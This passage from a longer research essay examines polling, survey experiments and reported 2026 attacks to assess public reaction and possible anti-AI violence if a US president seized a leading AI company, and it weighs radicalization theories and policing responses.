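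Distrust could do more damage if people saw the government and the companies as a single group. In a January 2026 poll for the Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, 54% of respondents thought the Trump administration was too close to Big Tech. When asked who benefits most from a president's AI policies, 49% chose Big Tech and 7% chose ordinary consumers and families. *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (Abrams, 2026) lists the blurring line between technology and government elites among the causes of anti-technology extremism. People who think Washington already works for the AI companies would probably see a takeover as a merger of the two, especially if it paid the owners well.

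### How many people support violence?

Estimates of American support for political violence range from less than 3% to more than a third. The differences come mainly from what pollsters ask and how carefully people answer.

PRRI, a research group that studies religion and politics, surveyed more than 5,500 adults in late 2025. According to PRRI's *Political Violence in America* (2026), 20% agreed that things were so far off track that "true American patriots may have to resort to violence" to save the country. In a Marist poll that fall, 30% agreed when asked a similar question that didn't mention patriots. But when PRRI asked about particular acts by people who shared the respondent's politics, 7% would justify damaging property as a protest, 6% pushing or punching an opponent, and 5% killing an opponent who posed a clear danger to the country.

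People asked about violence to save the country may imagine a country that needs saving, so they can agree without supporting any violence that has actually happened. Their answers also depend on who is in power. Republican agreement with PRRI's statement peaked at 35% in August 2021, under Biden, and had fallen to 19% by the end of 2025. Democratic agreement rose from 12% to 17% in the last few months of 2025. The same seizure of an AI company might therefore anger different people depending on which party's president ordered it.

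YouGov's *Political Violence and Free Speech* (2026) shows how much wording matters within a single survey. YouGov questioned 1,115 adult citizens from April 27 to 30, days after a gunman opened fire outside the White House Correspondents' Dinner. When asked what could be justified to protect the country from "radical extremists", 23% chose taking up arms against the government and 19% chose physical violence, even though taking up arms is a form of physical violence. The phrase "taking up arms" may have reminded people of the American Revolution. Only 13% thought that violence to hold politicians accountable could ever be justified, and 5% thought they might ever resort to it themselves.

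Kennedy (2025), in *Support for Violence in the U.S*, tried to find out what people mean when they answer such questions. In September 2025 he asked 502 Americans whether violence to achieve political goals was "ever justified", and 14.5% said it sometimes could be. An AI interviewer then asked them what they had in mind. Many mentioned the American Revolution or the French resistance to the Nazis. Only about 15 people, less than 3% of the sample, were thinking of violence in the present-day United States.

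Kennedy's method is a clear improvement on a yes-or-no question, but his results are preliminary, and his lowest figure may be too low for judging resistance to a government takeover of AI. Of the 73 people who thought violence could be justified, 33 mentioned future situations, and some described a military takeover or an authoritarian government. Opponents might see a president's seizure of the leading AI companies in the same way. Kennedy was right not to count people whose support was only hypothetical in 2025 as supporters of current violence, but they are relevant here.

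Careless answers also inflate the figures, particularly for rare opinions. Suppose that 3% of people truly support violence and that 15% of respondents click "yes" or "no" at random. Half of the careless respondents will click "yes", adding 7.5 points, so the poll will show about 10%. The political scientist Sean Westwood and his colleagues demonstrated this problem in *Current Research Overstates American Support for Political Violence* (2022). The median of earlier estimates was 18.5%, but Westwood's team got a median of 2.9% when they asked about specific acts and accounted for inattentive respondents. IDEA's *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025), which summarizes Kennedy's research, likewise blames "bogus respondents" and people's tendency to be less inhibited online.

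A small poll from May 2026 gives a rough idea of how much of this noise remains. In Verasight's *Views on political violence* (2026), about 7% of 504 adults found it acceptable to physically assault someone in support of a political cause they agreed with, and about 6% of a similar group found it acceptable for a cause they disagreed with. Hardly anyone can want their opponents to assault people, so many of the 7% were probably careless, joking or comfortable with violence in general.

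The highest estimate, from the Network Contagion Research Institute, is the least trustworthy. The institute reported in City Journal that 38% of its respondents thought killing Trump would be at least somewhat justified. Fox News' *New bombshell study reveals assassination culture* notes that the institute did not use a random sample. The 38% also includes everyone who answered "somewhat" or higher, which counts hesitant respondents at the bottom of the scale as supporters of murder.

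The low estimates are more believable but only partly reassuring. Three percent of American adults is still about 8 million people, even if nearly all of them will never attack anyone. None of these polls asked about violence against a government that had taken control of AI, so they measure a general willingness to excuse violence rather than likely resistance to such a government.

### Police legitimacy in London

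A study of young men in London provides some evidence that legitimacy makes people less accepting of violence. In *Monopolizing Force?* (2013), Jonathan Jackson, Tom Tyler and colleagues surveyed young men from ethnic minorities about the police and about when violence was acceptable. They asked about violence to protect oneself or settle disputes, and about political violence, such as in protests. Men who thought the police treated people fairly were more likely to see them as legitimate, and those who saw them as legitimate were less accepting of both kinds of violence.

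Jackson and colleagues suggested that legitimacy "crowds out" private violence. People who believe that the right to use force belongs to the police are less likely to think that anyone else has it. If the same holds for AI, people who trusted the government to deal with dangerous models would be less likely to see burning down a data center as self-defense. A seizure that people saw as unlawful could make private violence seem more acceptable, even to those with no particular interest in AI.

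The study can't show that fair policing caused the men to reject violence. Men who already approved of violence may have had worse encounters with the police, or may have disliked them for other reasons. The researchers also measured attitudes rather than acts. And the men were judging officers they might meet in the street, whereas most Americans would never meet the officials who seized an AI company and would have to judge their fairness from the news.

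### From a poll to a real seizure

Stated support for a hypothetical policy doesn't predict what people would do if a government carried it out. Many people haven't thought about the policy. On the day of the ITIF survey, 56% of adults had heard little or nothing about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. In June, 56% of respondents to a Verasight survey said they weren't familiar enough with the dispute over Anthropic's model to choose between the company and the government. Toscano and Stone, who surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, warned in *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (2026) that their own respondents' claims about changing their votes "should be taken with a grain of salt". People's claims about how they would react to federal agents in a data center deserve even more skepticism.

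Survey respondents also give up nothing when they answer a hypothetical question. Only about 9% of people in the June Verasight survey had used Claude in the previous month, so most Americans lost nothing when the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its models. Roughly 45% had used ChatGPT, and about as many had used Gemini. In the October ABC poll, half of Americans thought AI was good for them personally, even though most thought it was bad for society. Support for a federal power to shut down unsafe AI might fall quickly if the government used it on a product as widely used as ChatGPT. Support might also rise if the shutdown followed a disaster.

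People who say they would not take part may also be wrong about themselves, and join in once enough others have, as in Granovetter's model. YouGov found that 63% of citizens thought the police and military would be likely to defeat a large armed uprising, which is a good reason not to take part. But that belief could change within days if soldiers refused their orders.

Polls also tend to miss the people whose cooperation a takeover would need most. A sample of 1,690 adults would probably include no one who trains frontier models or who would have to carry out an order to seize them.

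## What experiments show about risk messages and presidential orders

Warnings about AI can raise public support for government action, though only by about seven percentage points in the largest experiment. When a president acts without Congress, approval falls by anywhere from zero to almost 20 points. These figures come from randomized experiments, which are better than polls at showing cause and effect. Researchers randomly choose who reads a warning, or who hears that the president acted alone, and compare the groups' answers.

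### Extinction headlines

Some critics of extinction warnings argue that they distract people from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, 9,300 of them American. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

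In February 2024, headlines about extinction raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and in June they raised them by 0.25 points. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses. In June, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. Participants still thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than extinction.

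A government could therefore probably warn about extinction without making people less worried about their jobs. But people can think AI is dangerous without wanting the state to control it. Hoes and Gilardi also asked about policies and petitions, but their article focuses on beliefs about risk.

### From worry to policy

Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an experiment with 1,200 Americans, done for a master's degree at Oxford. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) One group read a frightening article about catastrophic AI, another read a more hopeful one about efforts to prevent a catastrophe, and a third read a mixture of the two. The frightening article raised the share of people who rated the risk "extremely high" from 2% to 9%.

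All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest among people who read the hopeful article, though the differences between the articles could have been due to chance. Those readers found their article more credible and were more likely to think regulation would work. The frightening article did the most to increase support for a six-month pause in AI development. Johanna warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Each tone was also represented by only one article, so some other difference between the articles might explain the results. Still, it makes sense that people would want to know whether regulation works before supporting it. A president who said only that AI might kill everyone could win less support for a takeover than one who also explained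 how the takeover would help.

In the largest experiment on policy, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a fictitious political statement that AI and automation would destroy jobs, with a promise to protect workers. This raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, from a baseline of about 64%. An optimistic statement lowered the share by 2.6 points, and a balanced one raised it by 4 points.

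The statements had a less obvious effect on which policies people chose. All three, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulating big technology companies. People may want politicians to do something about AI before they have decided what, which would be a weak mandate for a policy as specific as taking over a company.

Battiston and colleagues also tested what people knew about AI and offered rewards for correct answers. Only 24% of the control group knew that language models work by prediction, which is below the 33% expected from guessing among the three options. The political statements didn't teach participants how AI works. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a politician's opinion of AI, but it doesn't show whether people who understood the technology would be more willing to accept state control.

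Telling people the danger is close may not help much either. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some Americans that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave others no date. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that people who read the early dates were not significantly more alarmed than those who read the distant ones. Support for policies such as retraining and a universal basic income barely changed among the 2,440 participants, according to ScienceBlog. A government convinced that superintelligence was a year away could struggle to make the public feel the same urgency.

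### Jobs, extinction and concentrated power

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages drawn from a list of 18, and asked which would be most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about inequality and mental health did poorly, and those about extinction came last overall.

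This method ranks messages, so it can't show how much any of them would change someone's mind. The lowest-ranked message could still be more effective than no message. The researchers also wanted to find ways to mobilize the public, and their conclusion that extinction is not an effective theme is more confident than a ranking allows.

A British trial by Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, is stronger evidence because it randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms. The original plan, on Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, complained that there was virtually no research on the subject. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur, reports the results. On an index of willingness to act, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58 and extinction 14. (These are relative scores, so 14 does not mean that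 14% of people were willing to act.)

The messages that get the most people to sign a petition may be poor arguments for a government takeover. Someone angry about a data center's water use has no obvious reason to want the government to run it. A warning about extinction is more relevant to state control, even if it persuades fewer people.

None of these experiments reports the effect of warning people that AI could help a company or government seize power. Inequality is the closest theme, and it did best among Americans aged 25 to 34, but people can object to inequality without worrying that anyone will seize power. This gap in the evidence is serious because a warning about concentrated power could turn people against a government takeover of AI as easily as against the companies.

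The evidence on emotions is also thin. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the British trial, while fear predicted support for regulation in the Oxford study. But the researchers randomly assigned what people read rather than how they felt, and people already inclined to act may have been angrier. The researchers didn't report an effect on hopelessness, support for nationalization or acceptance of violence in any of the experiments. The experiments can't settle whether warnings about extinction push a few people toward violence, and their samples were probably too small to detect such an effect.

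### When a president acts alone

Unilateral action is action a president takes without new authority from Congress. In *The Public Cost of Unilateral Action*, Reeves and Rogowski asked roughly 1,700 American adults to judge three imaginary presidential candidates. One wanted to let doctors in veterans' hospitals prescribe marijuana, the second wanted tax breaks for corporations, and the third wanted to send troops to Eastern Europe. Some participants read that the candidates would work with Congress to pass a bill, and others read that the candidates would "act without Congress".

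Compared with passing a bill, acting alone reduced approval of the candidate's handling of marijuana by 19 points, of corporate taxes by 12 and of the troops by 6. It also reduced support for the candidates by 12, 9 and 3 points respectively, though the 3-point drop could have been chance. Participants were roughly 20 points less likely to think that a candidate who acted alone respected the rule of law, and they didn't see such candidates as stronger leaders.

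The penalty was largest among people who agreed with the candidate's policy. Opponents already disapproved, so they had less approval to withdraw. If the same is true of AI, a president who seized a company could lose the most approval among people who wanted the government to take control.

*When it comes to executive actions, Americans' partisan and policy preferences trump constitutional concerns* (Christenson and Kriner, 2016) came to almost the opposite conclusion. The researchers told some Americans that President Barack Obama was trying to cap student loan payments through legislation, and others that he was doing it alone. Support was 73% in the first group and 71% in the second, a difference that could easily have been chance. An experiment on immigration also found no significant difference. When the researchers asked about bypassing Congress in general, Democrats strongly supported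 it and Republicans almost uniformly opposed it. Independents were more supportive if they had read that Congress was gridlocked. The academic version of this research, *Constitutional Qualms or Politics as Usual?* (2017), draws on five experiments in nationally representative surveys.

The most likely reason for the disagreement is that Reeves and Rogowski's candidates had no party. Participants who knew nothing else about Candidate Jones could judge only his policy and his methods, whereas almost everyone had an opinion of Obama. Christenson and Kriner's experiments are more realistic in this respect, because people would know which president had ordered a real takeover.

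But Reeves and Rogowski make the good point that presidents avoid acting alone when they expect it to hurt them politically, so the actions they take tend to be ones the public will tolerate. Researchers who study only those actions would underestimate the penalty for acting alone. No president has yet tried to seize a leading AI company, and that may be partly because the public would react badly.

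### Emergencies, courts and Congress

A president who seized an AI company would almost certainly cite an emergency. In *Executive Power in Crisis*, Lowande and Rogowski (2021) tested whether emergencies affect public opinion by asking more than 8,000 American adults about policies to fight Covid-19 in 2020. People rated the policies about equally whether the president imposed them alone or Congress passed them. A majority supported or were indifferent to even drastic measures, such as suspending Congress or delaying the presidential election.

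This is weaker evidence than it looks that an emergency removes the penalty for acting alone. If fear of the virus had been the reason, people in badly affected areas should have been more tolerant of presidential power than people elsewhere, and they were not. How worried people were about their own health made no difference either. Their party and ideology predicted their views much better. The experiment therefore suggests that an AI emergency would not much change what most people think of the president. However, everyone knew that the pandemic was real, which might not be true of an AI emergency.

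Gridlock may do little to excuse a president who acts alone. In *Unilateral Inaction*, Reeves and Rogowski (2022) found that people rated presidents lower for acting alone than for leaving things as they were, even when they shared the president's policy views. Some Americans who want state control of AI might therefore prefer no takeover to one that bypasses Congress.

Christenson and Kriner (2017), in *Mobilizing the Public Against the President*, found in five experiments that challenges from Congress also reduced support for unilateral action across a range of policies. *The Specter of Supreme Court Criticism*, by the same researchers, found evidence that even speculation about a legal challenge could influence opinion. A ruling is a stronger challenge than speculation, so an injunction against a president who had already seized an AI company might reduce support much more, or supporters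 might dismiss the judge as biased.

In *Exploring Citizen Assessments of Unilateral Executive Authority*, Braman varied what experts said about whether the Constitution allowed an action, and found that people think differently about whether an action is desirable and whether it is legitimate. A poll that measures only approval of a government takeover of AI could therefore miss people who are glad it happened but think the president had no right to do it.

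### If the two effects met

Suppose half of Americans would approve of a takeover passed by Congress if nobody had warned them about AI beforehand. Suppose also that a warning raises approval by 6.7 points, as much as the job-loss statement raised demand for intervention. If the president then acts alone, approval falls by one of the penalties found in the experiments.

| Source of the penalty | Penalty for acting alone | Approval of the takeover |
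|---|---|---|
| Reeves and Rogowski, marijuana | 19 points | 37.7% |
| Reeves and Rogowski, corporate taxes | 12 points | 44.7% |
| Reeves and Rogowski, troops | 6 points | 50.7% |
| Christenson and Kriner, student loans | 2 points | 54.7% |
| Lowande and Rogowski, pandemic | About 0 | 56.7% |

This is an illustration, not a forecast. The warning outweighs the penalty only if the penalty is below 6.7 points, and some published penalties are larger than that while others are smaller. The figures also come from different years, populations and questions. The 6.7-point gain is probably too high, because it measures a general wish for politicians to intervene. The penalties may be too low, because they were measured for promises and ordinary policies rather than for armed agents in a server room.

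Adding the effects also ignores Reeves and Rogowski's finding about supporters. Suppose 90% of people who favor state control would approve of the takeover if Congress voted for it, and 70% if the president acted alone. Among everyone else, the figures are 10% and 5%. If half the country favors state control, acting alone lowers overall approval by 12.5 points. If a warning raises that half to 56.7%, the drop grows to 13.5 points, because approval falls more among supporters and they are now a larger share of the public. That change is small, but a warning that made people suspicious of concentrated power could have a much larger effect.

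### An experiment nobody has run

No published experiment appears to have varied both what people learn about AI and how a president takes control of it. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a trial registered in June 2026, combines different videos with information about capital, but it mainly measures beliefs about the economy and support for regulation, redistribution and taxes rather than reactions to a president.

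A suitable experiment would randomly assign people to see no warning or a warning about jobs, extinction or concentrated power. They would then read that the government had taken over a leading AI company, either to slow AI down or to beat China. Some would read that Congress had voted for it, others that the president had acted alone, and others that a court had then ruled against the president. Naming the president in only some versions would help separate the effect of procedure from that of party. Researchers could ask whether people approved, whether they thought the president had the right to do it, and which specific forms of resistance they would accept.

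Even a simple version of this experiment, with one warning and two ways of acting, would need about 12,500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that the warning changed the penalty by five points. Support for violence is harder to study because it is so rare. If 3% of one group and 4% of another accepted a violent act, researchers would need about 5,300 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting the difference.

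They would also need to contact people again weeks later, because the experiments on AI warnings mostly recorded reactions minutes after people had read something, and the effects may fade quickly. After a real takeover, people would hear from the president, the company and their friends for months.

Stated intentions can also overstate what people will do. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, almost 43% of participants said they intended to sign a petition, but only around 3% did so on the website. More than a quarter signed one in the British trial, so the gap isn't always that wide. But signing a petition is easy, and neither figure helps much to predict who would resign from a job or confront a soldier.

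Like people who answer polls, the participants in these experiments gave up nothing. Researchers could prepare a survey and wait for the government to restrict another popular model, since they couldn't ethically seize a company as an experiment. They could then compare that model's users with users of a different one, before and after the order. Researchers had less than three weeks to try this when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June 2026.

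## What the record of anti-AI violence shows

Attacks on people and property connected with AI were rare in 2026, while peaceful opposition was widespread and often successful. The attacks matter because surveys and experiments are too small to detect the few people who might turn violent over a government takeover of AI. But the cases are too few to support firm conclusions, no court is known to have reached a verdict in any of them, and nobody has linked any of them to state control of AI.

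### The attacks of 2026

| Date | Target | Evidence of motive | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 6 | Home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman | Note reading "NO DATA CENTERS" | No arrest reported by late October |
| April 10 | Home of Sam Altman, then OpenAI's headquarters, in San Francisco | Alleged writings about human extinction | One man charged with attempted murder and other crimes; he pleaded not guilty |
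| April 12 | Altman's home again | None reported | Two people arrested on suspicion of negligently firing a gun |
| June 21 | Substation serving data centers in Mesa, Arizona | None reported | One man indicted on five felony charges; trial set for March 10, 2027 |
| Mid-September | Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and a nearby AI company | Graffiti reading "burn the data centers" | One woman questioned and released |

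On April 1, Gibson spoke in favor of rezoning a site in his district for a data center, and the crowd booed him. The city's development commission approved the plan. Five days later, someone fired 13 shots at his front door while he and his eight-year-old son slept, but neither was hurt. Police called it "an isolated, targeted incident", according to CBS News' *Indianapolis city councilor says his home was shot at 13 times*, and a neighborhood group fighting the data center condemned the shooting. Abrams writes that only one of Gibson's constituents turned to violence, but police had not publicly identified a suspect, so the attacker may not have been a constituent.

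Authorities allege that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail that set fire to the gate of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's San Francisco home, and that less than an hour later he threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026) reports that his writings warned of "impending extinction". Authorities say he traveled to the city to kill Altman, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026).

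His lawyer called the case "a property crime at best" (Bloomberg Government, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, 2026) and later said that he had been suffering from acute psychosis (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). In June, police were looking for a young woman they thought might be a co-conspirator. She had asked his hotel for a late checkout (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026), which is thin evidence of a conspiracy.

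The Arizona case may have nothing to do with opposition to AI. Prosecutors accuse a 23-year-old man of trying to blow up the substation and causing $150,000 in damage, but KJZZ's *AZ man faces 5 felony charges* (2026) gives no motive. People attack power equipment for many reasons, and most substations serve data centers, offices or homes.

The Montreal attack was less dramatic than the headline *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*. In that article, Wilkins (2026) quotes a police spokesperson who described broken windows and graffiti. The attack is still notable because police think about ten people took part, whereas the evidence in the other cases points to one or two.

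In October, McCabe (2026) reviewed the American cases for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, in *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* McCabe classed the Gibson shooting and the April 10 attack as terrorism, meaning violence intended to kill and to advance a political goal by intimidating a wider public. According to a summary in the Brazilian magazine Exame, *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026), the study found no link between the two attacks and no organization behind them.

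By early September, vandals had also destroyed more than 240 of Flock Safety's AI-powered license-plate cameras. These cameras are mainly a police tool, so the most common AI-related sabotage in the United States may already be aimed at state surveillance rather than chatbots.

The number of attacks depends on what counts as anti-AI. Abrams includes an alleged plot to attack a mixed martial arts event at the White House with drones, because one suspect had reportedly been in contact with a group whose complaints included data centers' use of water. Lubrano (2026), in *A Silent Escalation*, adds several European cases, such as a power cut in Berlin that a group called Vulkangruppe caused by burning cables. These attackers may oppose modern technology in general.

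Abrams thinks anti-technology violence is accelerating, and Lubrano describes a quiet escalation over fifteen years. They may be right, but Lubrano acknowledges that nobody has compiled a comprehensive global database of such attacks and that officials have often misclassified them. Without such a database, it is hard to tell whether attacks have become more common or journalists have become more interested in them.

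### The much larger peaceful opposition

Data Center Watch, a project of the security firm 10a Labs, counted 142 groups opposing data centers in 24 American states in its first report. Between May 2024 and March 2025, local opposition helped to block $18 billion in projects and delay another $46 billion. The next report counted $98 billion in blocked or delayed projects from March to June 2025 alone. These figures somewhat overstate opponents' power, because most of the money is in projects that were only delayed, and a project can stall for several reasons at once. Still, they show that a large movement was winning well before the attacks of 2026.

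Opponents of data centers were also winning elections. According to the first report, voters in Warrenton, Virginia, removed the town council members who had supported an Amazon data center. Wu reports in *Shots fired at home of Indiana politician* that on the day of the Gibson shooting, Maine's House of Representatives voted to block most data centers in the state until November 2027.

Opponents in Indianapolis also had more success after the shooting than before. In early July, the development commission rejected calls for a moratorium on data centers (Hedrick, 2026, *Indianapolis Leaders Consider Data Center Halt*). In August, the city council voted 23–1 in favor of one, and the public cheered (McDaniel, 2026, *Data Center Moratorium Moves Forward After Indy Council Vote*). Gibson and other councilors face election campaigns against them over the issue (Indianapolis Business Journal, 2026,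 *Data centers fuel campaigns against incumbent Indy councilors*).

Residents had been protesting for months before the shooting, and councilors wanted to keep their seats. That gave them a more ordinary reason to change course than fear caused by the shooting.

Peaceful opposition can still turn hostile. Gliha and Freeman (2026), in *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*, describe threats against local officials and arrests of residents at public meetings. Counting the two together would be misleading, because a threat to an official is violent opposition, but a resident might be arrested only for refusing to stop speaking.

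### From grievance to attack

Lubrano, who studies political violence at the University of Bath, treats anti-technology extremism as a movement with a long history. Its followers believe that technology threatens their livelihoods (material security), their sense of who they are (ontological security), and humanity or nature (existential security). Many see technology as a single "mega-machine" in which people are cogs. In his book *Stop the Machines*, Lubrano found these ideas mainly among insurrectionary anarchists, eco-extremists and eco-fascists.

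Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, of the Royal Military College of Canada, has developed a framework that concentrates on AI. He divides grievances into three areas:

- **Economic order.** People lose jobs, a few companies collect most of the profits, and the neighbors of data centers pay for them in water, noise and higher electricity bills.
- **State and institutional power.** Governments fail to regulate AI, or use it themselves to watch and kill people. Veilleux-Lepage puts the fear of extinction here, because people who hold it may also believe that institutions are too slow or too compromised to prevent the disaster.
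- **Social and personal life.** AI can weaken communities and people's sense of identity, or harm someone directly. One example is a 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2024 after long conversations with a companion chatbot.

All three involve the accountability gap. Suppose an algorithm denies someone's benefits claim. Its designers have never heard of the claimant, and the clerk who sends the letter did not make the decision. Veilleux-Lepage argues that angry people who cannot find whoever is responsible may attack a visible target instead, such as a chief executive, a local politician or a building. Giving the best-known people bodyguards may shift the danger to people who have none.

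He also argues that violence becomes more likely when people think they have no lawful remedy. AI makes this worse because it can change people's lives within months, while courts and legislatures take years to respond.

Veilleux-Lepage differs from Lubrano in three ways. He treats AI as a distinct source of grievance rather than one of many hated technologies. He expects violence from people who belong to no movement, including workers and the relatives of people AI has harmed. He also adds the accountability gap, which Lubrano's account of movements does not cover. Lubrano narrowed the disagreement in June, when he wrote that anti-technology views are not limited to his three movements and that grievances about AI touch all three kinds of security.

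The two best-documented attacks fit only part of Veilleux-Lepage's framework. Both targeted visible people, as he would expect, but neither victim was a stand-in for someone who couldn't be identified. Gibson had defended a particular building at a public meeting, and Altman runs a company that is openly trying to build AGI. Their attackers may have chosen them because they were themselves responsible for something the attackers hated.

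The framework is also hard to test. Veilleux-Lepage says these grievances are necessary but not sufficient for this kind of violence, which is sensible, since hundreds of millions of people have them and only a handful have allegedly acted. But because the grievances are so common, they are of little use for predicting who will attack. He also discusses a warehouse fire in California in April, allegedly set by a worker angry about his pay. He concedes that the worker did not mention AI, yet uses the case as a template for what might come, and almost any attack by an unhappy employee could fit that template.

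The Luddites are the usual historical comparison. Starting in 1811, English textile workers broke nearly 1,000 knitting frames in about three months. Many were skilled workers who objected not to machinery itself but to employers using it to cut wages and make shoddy goods. Most could not vote, and the law banned trade unions. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the government sent thousands of soldiers to the affected counties. Violence against machines seems to have declined in later decades as Britain introduced labor and welfare reforms, though historians disagree about how much the reforms contributed.

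The people of Indianapolis had far better options than the Luddites. They could vote, organize and pack a meeting, and their council listened. The Luddites had broad support in their communities, which often hid them from the authorities, whereas the group closest to the Gibson shooting rejected any association with it.

The comparison is closer for people who fear extinction. A town can block a data center by refusing to rezone land, but nobody holds a public hearing before a company trains a more powerful model. Someone who wants to stop the training has to persuade Congress, the president or the company, and may believe there is very little time. Local victories over data centers might not reassure that person.

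### Do warnings of extinction cause violence?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of what she regards as panic about AI, and Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, argue that extinction rhetoric radicalizes vulnerable people. Someone who believes that a few companies will soon kill everyone may decide that almost anything is justified to stop them. Veilleux-Lepage argues that such a person could reach this conclusion without distorting what AI safety researchers write, just by adding the belief that lawful methods have failed.

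Stop AI and PauseAI, two groups that campaign against the development of more powerful AI, say they reject violence. In November 2025, Stop AI said that one of its founders had assaulted another member and renounced nonviolence, and that it had warned the police and AI companies about him. Critics can cite this as evidence that such groups attract dangerous people, but the group was also well placed to notice the change in him and warn others.

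Others put more of the blame on politicians and AI companies. Abrams points out that AI executives have also talked about existential risk, and that slow democratic processes can make people feel they must act alone. If extinction rhetoric is dangerous, it is odd to blame only the activists, since a warning from the head of an AI company is probably more frightening than one from an unknown protester.

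Only the case against Moreno-Gama provides direct evidence of a link to extinction warnings, and it is ambiguous. The writings attributed to him are about extinction, and his lawyer says he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the danger. She also says he started seeing a psychiatrist in February, two months before the attack. According to Courthouse News, prosecutors have complained that the defense blacked out most of a doctor's report, so outsiders can't judge how ill he was. He could have been both psychotic and sincerely afraid of AI.

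He also seems to have been influenced by a killing that had nothing to do with AI. Lubrano writes that, months before the attack, Moreno-Gama reportedly suggested "Luigi'ing" chief executives in a podcast interview. The term refers to Luigi Mangione, who became a hero to some people online after being accused of killing the health insurance executive Brian Thompson in 2024. If the allegations are true, Moreno-Gama may have chosen his target out of fear of extinction and concluded from the Thompson case that violence would win admirers. In a document he allegedly carried, he wrote of needing to "set an example" for others, like the person in threshold models of revolt who acts first and hopes that others will follow.

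The other attacks provide little support for the critics. The note at Gibson's house and the reported graffiti in Montreal were about data centers, and nobody has published a motive for the rest.

A third of American adults, roughly 90 million people, see a high risk of human extinction from AI. One person is known to face charges of attacking someone because of that fear. Warnings about this risk clearly aren't enough to make an ordinary person violent. But when they reach tens of millions of people, they could still lead one of them to carry out an attack, which could be deadly.

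GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) cites a study that found a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. The association doesn't show that the fear came first, and people who are generally distrustful may score high on both.

The evidence therefore fits a modest version of the critics' claim, that a warning can give a purpose to someone already close to violence. Activists have good reason to avoid calling individual executives murderers and to tell frightened people what they can lawfully do. But the risk doesn't justify ending the warnings, because the danger from AI may be real. A government that wanted public consent for a takeover would also have to explain that danger, and would run the same small risk of encouraging violence.

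### When police treat opponents as a threat

Abrams reports that American law enforcement has begun to monitor local opposition to data centers as a possible national security threat. Federal agencies and regional intelligence centers have written more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports on hostility to AI and other technology, according to MLXIO's *AI Hatred Sparks New Threat Label*, which summarizes documents WIRED obtained. Some of this may be routine work after two attempts on people's lives. It would be more worrying if officers were keeping files on residents for attending zoning meetings.

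Veilleux-Lepage and Lubrano both warn that treating all opponents as potential terrorists could create more terrorists. People who complain peacefully and then find themselves under surveillance may conclude that peaceful complaint is pointless, as the radicals had told them. Lubrano wants governments to protect likely targets and pursue violent networks while engaging with lawful critics, including those who fear human extinction.

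The history of nuclear power offers some support. In 1977, French police killed one protester and wounded more than 100 at the site of the Superphénix reactor, and parts of a mostly peaceful movement later turned to sabotage. The sociologist Dieter Rucht, whom Veilleux-Lepage cites, found that governments that talked to opponents early and made concessions tended to avoid the worst escalation. Those governments may have faced milder opponents to begin with. Anti-nuclear movements also stayed mostly peaceful during the Cold War, even though many members feared the end of civilization.

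McCabe's study cites the more extreme example of the African National Congress, which formed an armed wing in 1961, after South African police had massacred protesters at Sharpeville and the government had banned the organization. Americans who oppose data centers are far from that position, since they can vote and often win.

But police can't ignore anti-AI activists. If the podcast interview was reported accurately, Moreno-Gama talked in public about killing executives months before the attack, and someone should have taken that seriously. Abrams recommends focusing narrowly on signs of violent intent. This would be fairer than monitoring everyone who dislikes AI, and probably more effective, since officers who collect the names of thousands of peaceful protesters have less time to look into serious threats.

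Publications for security professionals urge similar caution. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* says two incidents do not establish a unified movement, and HSToday's *The Three-Vector Problem in Counterterrorism and Targeted Violence Prevention* adds that they do not prove all anti-AI sentiment is dangerous.

### How a takeover could change the targets

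A state takeover might calm some of this anger by giving people someone to hold accountable. A worker who lost a job to AI, or a family harmed by a chatbot, could complain to a named agency, appeal its decisions and vote against the president who appointed its head. Veilleux-Lepage counts clear responsibility and accessible remedies as counterterrorism measures because they leave fewer people with nobody to turn to.

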